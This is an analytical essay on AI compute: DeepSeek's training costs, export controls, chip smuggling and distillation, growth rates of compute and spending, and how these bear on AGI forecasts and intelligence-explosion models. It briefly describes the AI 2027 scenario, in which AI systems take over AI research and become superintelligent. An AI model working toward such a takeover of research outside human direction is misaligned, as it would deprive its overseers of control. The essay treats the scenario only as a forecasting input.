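DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. Both came close to the best American models. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, largely because V3 appeared to have cost so little.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is 2,048 H800s running for about eight weeks. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model that size. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

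The $5.6 million covered only V3's training, not earlier research and experiments, staff, or the reinforcement learning that produced R1. DeepSeek also calculated the figure as if it had rented the chips by the hour. Buying 2,048 H800s at around $30,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, would have cost about $61 million. Comparisons between V3's $5.6 million and the billions that American labs spent in a year were therefore misleading, though V3 was an unusually efficient model.

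V3 is also weak evidence about the effects of the later controls, because DeepSeek's skilled team trained it on chips that were nearly unrestricted. They used a couple of thousand H800s, which Nvidia sold legally in China until October 2023 and which matched the H100's peak speed for this kind of work.

DeepSeek's next attempt went worse. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The two companies kept working together, and Huawei had a team at DeepSeek's headquarters in late 2025, as The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported.

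### Renting, smuggling and distillation

DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their newest models in South-East Asia. They leased data centres there from non-Chinese owners, which was legal at the time, and increasingly used Chinese chips for inference.

Other buyers turned to smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

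The shortage affected customers as well as researchers. Moonshot, a Beijing lab, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 to excellent benchmark results, but soon had to acknowledge complaints that it was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage helps explain why Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies abroad can then run the models on their own Nvidia chips, so a lab reaches users it couldn't serve itself. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity also encouraged many of the technical ideas that Chinese labs have shared.

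Chinese labs have also saved compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A model learning by reinforcement may need dozens of attempts to find a good solution, but a distilled model can copy one that the stronger model has already found. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

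If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That couldn't replace pretraining, but it is a lot of material for the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation contributed to particular models. In July 2026 the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

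### Moonshot and DeepSeek after the November rule

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that a lab with relatively few chips can stay near the frontier. In August 2026 it was four points behind Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis' index. But Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, which leaves it exposed to the new rule.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by The Business Times. Computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The person thought Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. This is one anonymous account of an internal forecast, and BIS could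 still license some of the overseas capacity.

DeepSeek is probably less exposed to US curbs on overseas computing, provided it still trains in China. Its V3.2 model trailed OpenAI's o3 by eight months. To catch up, DeepSeek will need either more Nvidia chips or an Ascend system that can sustain a long training run. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, calls 2027 "a critical year" for Chinese hardware.

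### Does a short lag mean compute matters less?

Chinese labs' success with so few chips could mean that compute matters less than American labs believe. Supporters of export controls argue that the gap between Chinese and American labs would be smaller without the controls, and that it will grow as training and serving require more chips.

A lag of several months is weaker evidence against compute than it seems, because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose a Chinese lab has the same methods as an American one but a fixed fraction of its compute, and a model's quality depends only on training compute and the efficiency of those methods. Then:

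lag in years = log(rival's compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency keeps improving 2.7-fold to sixfold a year, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would be only 8 to 11 months behind. Compute could therefore be extremely important even though DeepSeek lags by only eight months.

Chinese companies also behave as though chips matter. They have paid high prices for smuggled chips and weak H20s, and Moonshot expects to need twice as long without its overseas data centres. Kimi K2's service was slow despite the model's efficient training. And if Chinese labs have relied heavily on distillation, part of their models' quality comes from American compute.

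Supporters of the controls have trouble explaining why K3 outscored models from Google, Meta and xAI, which all probably had more compute. Distillation may be part of the answer, but good research could be too. If Chinese labs needed chips so badly, it is also odd that China restricted H20 imports and that Nvidia sold no H200s there for at least two months after Trump's decision. Perhaps Beijing was willing to slow its labs down to give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

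Lack of money also explains some of the compute gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax spent about $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025, so it could not have bought a frontier lab's fleet of chips even without export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance could afford far more, so the controls probably hold them back more than they do MiniMax.

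Critics also argue that the controls have strengthened China's chip industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman cites Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China, which rose to 572,000 in the first half of 2026 from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The controls have surely brought Huawei customers, but the company lacks enough memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, which other US controls restrict, so extra demand can raise its output only slowly.

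American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the November rule, which makes the rule a weaker test of the two views. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, and a person familiar with it partly blamed those defences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while losing compute mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. If he is right, steady updates but long waits for flagships in 2027 would point to a shortage of chips. If Moonshot instead trained a competitive K4 on Chinese chips within its usual six months, the case that compute matters less would be much stronger.

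## How fast can compute grow, and what does that mean for AGI forecasts?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total. This can continue for a few years while the two labs take a larger share of that total. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does.

The table's rates for the world's stock in 2025, OpenAI's compute and hyperscalers' capital spending come from an analysis Epoch AI published in May 2026. The 2.6-fold and 2.5-fold rates come from Epoch AI's shorter analyses from that autumn, and the two labs' spending rates come from its *Our latest work*.

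| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3-fold |
| World stock of AI compute | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Compute in the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| OpenAI's compute | 2023 to 2025 | About 4-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | To 2026 | 3-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | 4-fold |
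| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 2025 | 1.7-fold |

The world's stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, according to Epoch AI, partly because chip sales surged in 2023. After such a surge, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while, but the two growth rates then converge. The stock's growth has already fallen to 2.6-fold a year, so it probably won't triple in a year again unless chip sales grow faster.

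Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that quarter's bill was for short-term capacity, which is more expensive than long-term capacity. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the same compute would have cost about $7.4 billion under long-term contracts, and Anthropic's spending would have grown about 3.9-fold a year since 2023 instead of 4.2-fold. A premium of that size barely changes the long-run trend. Spending growth can also understate growth in compute, because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

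### How long can two labs outgrow the world?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep growing faster than the total, their share rises like this:

share after t years = starting share × (labs' growth ÷ world's growth)^t

The table starts from 20% and assumes that the two labs quadruple their compute every year.

| Years from the end of 2025 | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
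|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100% |

If world compute tripled every year, the two labs would run out of room to grow in summer 2031. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the recent rate, they would run out in spring 2029.

Other developers also want a larger share. The five best-supplied American labs had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If all five quadrupled their compute each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every working AI chip in the world by early 2028. Google and Meta would have to stop using AI chips to choose advertisements and videos, and cloud companies would have none left for other customers. So the labs' compute growth will slow well before they hold 100% of the total.

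OpenAI's plans already imply slightly slower growth. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year in the two years before. More efficient chips would raise the growth in compute to about 3.4-fold a year.

### What would fourfold growth cost?

Once the labs can't take a larger share, the whole industry has to grow fourfold a year for them to do so. The spending this requires depends on how quickly chips improve:

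growth in spending = growth in new compute ÷ gain in performance per dollar

If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, spending must rise about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3) for compute to grow fourfold. The table starts from $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, the round figure Epoch AI uses.

| Growth in new compute per year | Growth in spending per year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
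| 4-fold | 3.1-fold | $3.1tn | $9.5tn | $29tn |
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | $2.3tn | $5.3tn | $12tn |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | $1.5tn | $2.4tn | $3.6tn |
| 1.3-fold | None | $1tn | $1tn | $1tn |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's annual output, so $29 trillion would be roughly a quarter of it. Epoch concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

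The hyperscalers are far below that path. Epoch AI projects that they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their capital spending was on track in June to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would have to borrow or raise much of the money for any faster increase, even if Epoch AI is right that finance isn't the immediate limit.

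Compute would still grow if spending stopped rising. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2027 and spending then stayed flat, each year's money would buy 30% more compute than the previous year's. The stock would grow 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. After those three years it would be about four times as large, compared with 64 times at the labs' recent pace.

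Revenue could pay for faster growth. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth must either slow before then or transform the economy.

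Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which would compound to 4.7-fold over a year, enough to keep up with fourfold growth in compute. But the company expects revenue of only $190 to $200 billion in 2028, or about 1.8-fold growth a year from the third quarter's level. If compute takes a constant share of revenue and becomes 30% more cost-effective each year, Anthropic's compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year. The company's forecast therefore implies a marked slowdown, although its revenue has exceeded expectations before.

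The wait between starting a project and selling the resulting product also gets longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this will slow compute growth, because investors facing uncertain returns will spend in steps, waiting to see what each generation of products earns before they pay for the next.

### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has fared

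*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group published a separate forecast of the compute behind the scenario. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated in April 2025 that the world had 10 million H100e and would have 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean expected world AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, because chips would deliver 1.35 times as much compute per unit of silicon each year and factories would produce 1.65 times as much AI silicon. Dean also expected the leading lab's share of world compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so the lab's own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

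| Measure | Forecast from April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | A little over 30 million sold by mid-2026 |
| Leading lab's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million for OpenAI, if it grew steadily |
| Leading lab's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40bn | OpenAI planned $50bn |
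| Leading lab's revenue, 2026 | $45bn | Anthropic earned $33.2bn in nine months |
| Power per H100e, 2025 | 750 watts | About 1,090 watts at OpenAI |

The forecast has been impressively accurate for such a fast-changing industry. If chip companies sell at least as many H100e in the second half of 2026 as in the first, total sales will pass 40 million by the end of the year, slightly ahead of the forecast. Anthropic's revenue for the year should reach about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third.

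Dean's forecast was less accurate about spending and chip manufacturing capacity. Dean predicted worldwide spending of $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, well below what five hyperscalers alone are spending, though not all of their spending is on AI data centres. Dean also thought a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely within three years, but TSMC was short of 3 nm capacity by 2026.

Dean's forecast was furthest off on the size of training runs. Dean expected the leading lab to finish a run of 10^27 operations by May 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4, which came out two months later, used half that, and that GPT-5 used about 6 × 10^25. Labs had roughly the compute Dean expected but seem to have put much less of it into single runs.

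A good forecast of compute doesn't make the scenario's AGI dates more likely. During 2027, the scenario's leading lab only about doubles its average compute, from 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the fourth. Over the same period, AI systems go from making research 4 times as fast to 2,000 times as fast. Nearly all of that acceleration comes from AI researchers finding better algorithms, so it depends on whether research can speed up that much without many more chips.

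### Projections to 2030 and beyond

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects slower growth than an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that the world will have about 370 GW of AI compute by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, while the AI Futures Project predicted 435 GW by 2030. *Compute Forecast* projects that yearly growth will fall from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because ASML can't build enough EUV lithography machines.

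Europe 2031 checked the forecast total against an estimate that chipmakers will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If those machines made only AI chips, they could make enough for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough for 390 to 430 GW, just above the forecast. This result depends heavily on the assumed half, because chips for phones and PCs need the same machines. Memory may also run short before EUV capacity does.

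That much compute could sustain the recent growth in training runs for some time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If training runs grew at that rate from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025, the largest would need about 6 × 10^29 in mid-2030. That would take about 60 million H100e running for nine months, with each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

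Even if chips never became more efficient than a GB200, 370 GW of facility power could run about 330 million H100e. A lab with a fifth of the world's compute could therefore barely manage such a run, and would need nearly all of its chips to do it.

Large models will also become more common. Epoch AI extrapolated current trends and projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass that threshold. About 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, so many companies other than the frontier labs will be able to afford a run of that size.

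Some forecasts convert chip counts into numbers of AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The estimate roughly indicates how much work AI could do if agents became reliable enough to replace people, but not when that will happen.

### What would slower compute growth do to AGI forecasts?

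Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. A lab that doubles its chips and also halves the compute its methods need has four times as much effective compute. A forecaster estimates how much is required for AGI and asks when labs will have it:

years needed = log(increase required) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from algorithms)

Nobody knows how much compute must increase to reach AGI. The table shows how the forecast date would change, if the required increase is 10,000-fold, when compute growth slows from quadrupling to doubling each year.

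| Assumption | Compute growth per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.5 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.7 |
| Compute slows and algorithms slow with it | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.0 |

Forecasts differ by more than two years depending on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) developed the pessimistic case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The metric comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

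Their argument has three steps. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, and these require compute, so algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Both compute and time horizons had grown at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Together, these assumptions imply:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

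If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's reported spending plans, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, they would reach a one-month horizon about seven years later than on that trend.

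They tested the link between compute and time horizon using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. One common slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, although the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. This supports the first step of the argument but doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic research.

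Progress since then has been much faster than the forecast. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the data Whitfill and colleagues used. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On the current trend, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) around September 2027, and even at the old seven-month pace they would reach it in mid-2028.

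The growth rate of time horizons has almost doubled, while OpenAI's compute grew only slightly faster in 2024 and 2025 than before. A strict link between the two growth rates can't explain this. Reinforcement learning may have made each unit of compute more useful for long tasks, or AI tools may have sped up research. The newer tasks also differ from the old ones, which may explain part of the change. A compute slowdown could still delay progress relative to this faster pace, but the evidence no longer supports a forecast that AI will take until 2033 to complete month-long tasks.

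### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Some researchers expect AI systems to improve AI research so much that progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Sceptics reply that researchers need compute to test their ideas.

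The central parameter in this dispute is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute.

The effect is large. Suppose a lab starts with labour and compute equally important, then gets 1,000 times as much research labour from AI without any extra compute for experiments. The standard economic formula for combining two inputs gives these results:

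| Elasticity | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the estimate is based on how much the labs responded by using more compute per employee.

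They then adjusted for the growing size of frontier models. Testing ideas near the scale of the best model takes far more compute than it did ten years ago, so each useful experiment costs more even though each calculation costs less. This adjustment lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 yearly observations therefore suggest either that labour easily replaces compute or that labour can't replace compute at all.

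The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run, which they would need to measure to test the second version. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research.

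The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers could test ideas in runs that used a thousandth of the final model's training compute, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. It is doubtful that such small runs would be enough to test the most valuable methods, because Gundlach and colleagues found that these methods save more compute at larger scales.

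Even plentiful AI labour may not produce explosive growth, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and compute are complements, explosive growth requires past discoveries to make new ones easier at a rapidly increasing rate. If they did, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, AI only needs to add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

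*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests whether AI progress has been fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly, because even a vast number of weak AI researchers would get stuck on the tasks they couldn't do, and a few excellent ones couldn't get enough work done.

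The study estimates a return for both the range of tasks and efficiency, meaning how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

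The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and so assumes away the sceptics' main objection.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that acceleration has already become self-sustaining. It calculates that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

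Epoch AI likens an 8-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gain of that size would make research about three times as productive at 15% a point, or about twice as productive at 9%. The lower rate would still help a lot, but not enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the effect is getting stronger, so it could pass the threshold soon.

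In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would rise a thousandfold in ten months, so it will soon be limited by the chips OpenAI has. A chip running an agent is also unavailable for the experiments the agent proposes.

Even in one of the best-known scenarios of rapid AI progress, experiments need several times as much compute as the AI agents doing the research. Dean's forecast for the scenario gives agents 6% of the leading lab's compute in late 2027 and experiments 35%, because running more agents would leave too little compute to test their ideas.

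It is also unrealistic to assume a fixed stock of chips, since the world's compute is still more than doubling each year. The evidence makes a long intelligence explosion on fixed hardware look doubtful, but a burst of rapid progress is quite plausible. A lab with more chips could benefit more from such a burst because it could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas.

### What would limits on capability do to demand for chips?

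On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

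Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss

DeepMind's formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, which is a perplexity of about 7.0. With ten times the compute, perplexity would fall to about 6.4, and no amount of compute could bring it below 5.4. If labs agreed to stop at 6.4, a lab using Chinchilla's methods would have no use for a pretraining run with more than ten times Chinchilla's compute. If better algorithms made training 2.7 times more efficient each year, a lab could reach 6.4 with about a seventh of that compute after two years.

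Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. If it did push them that way, labs would move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and total demand for chips might hardly fall.

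A limit based on a broader measure of capability would affect more of a lab's work. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2026. If such a limit halved the compute it needed for R&D, its total need for compute would fall by about 36%. Compute used to serve customers would have to grow to about 2.4 times its current level to make up the difference, which would take about 15 months if it doubled every year.

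Customers would probably keep finding uses for models that had stopped improving. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic earn over $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities then freeze, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Labs below the limit would also want chips to catch up. But the leading labs could no longer use extra chips to build a more capable model, so they would have less reason to outbid each other.

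A limit might therefore slow new orders more than it reduced the use of existing chips. Labs have already promised to pay for much of the capacity due to open by 2030, and most of Anthropic's commitments would remain even if it stopped training larger models. Anthropic would then have a strong incentive to use that capacity for customers' work, or to argue for a higher limit.
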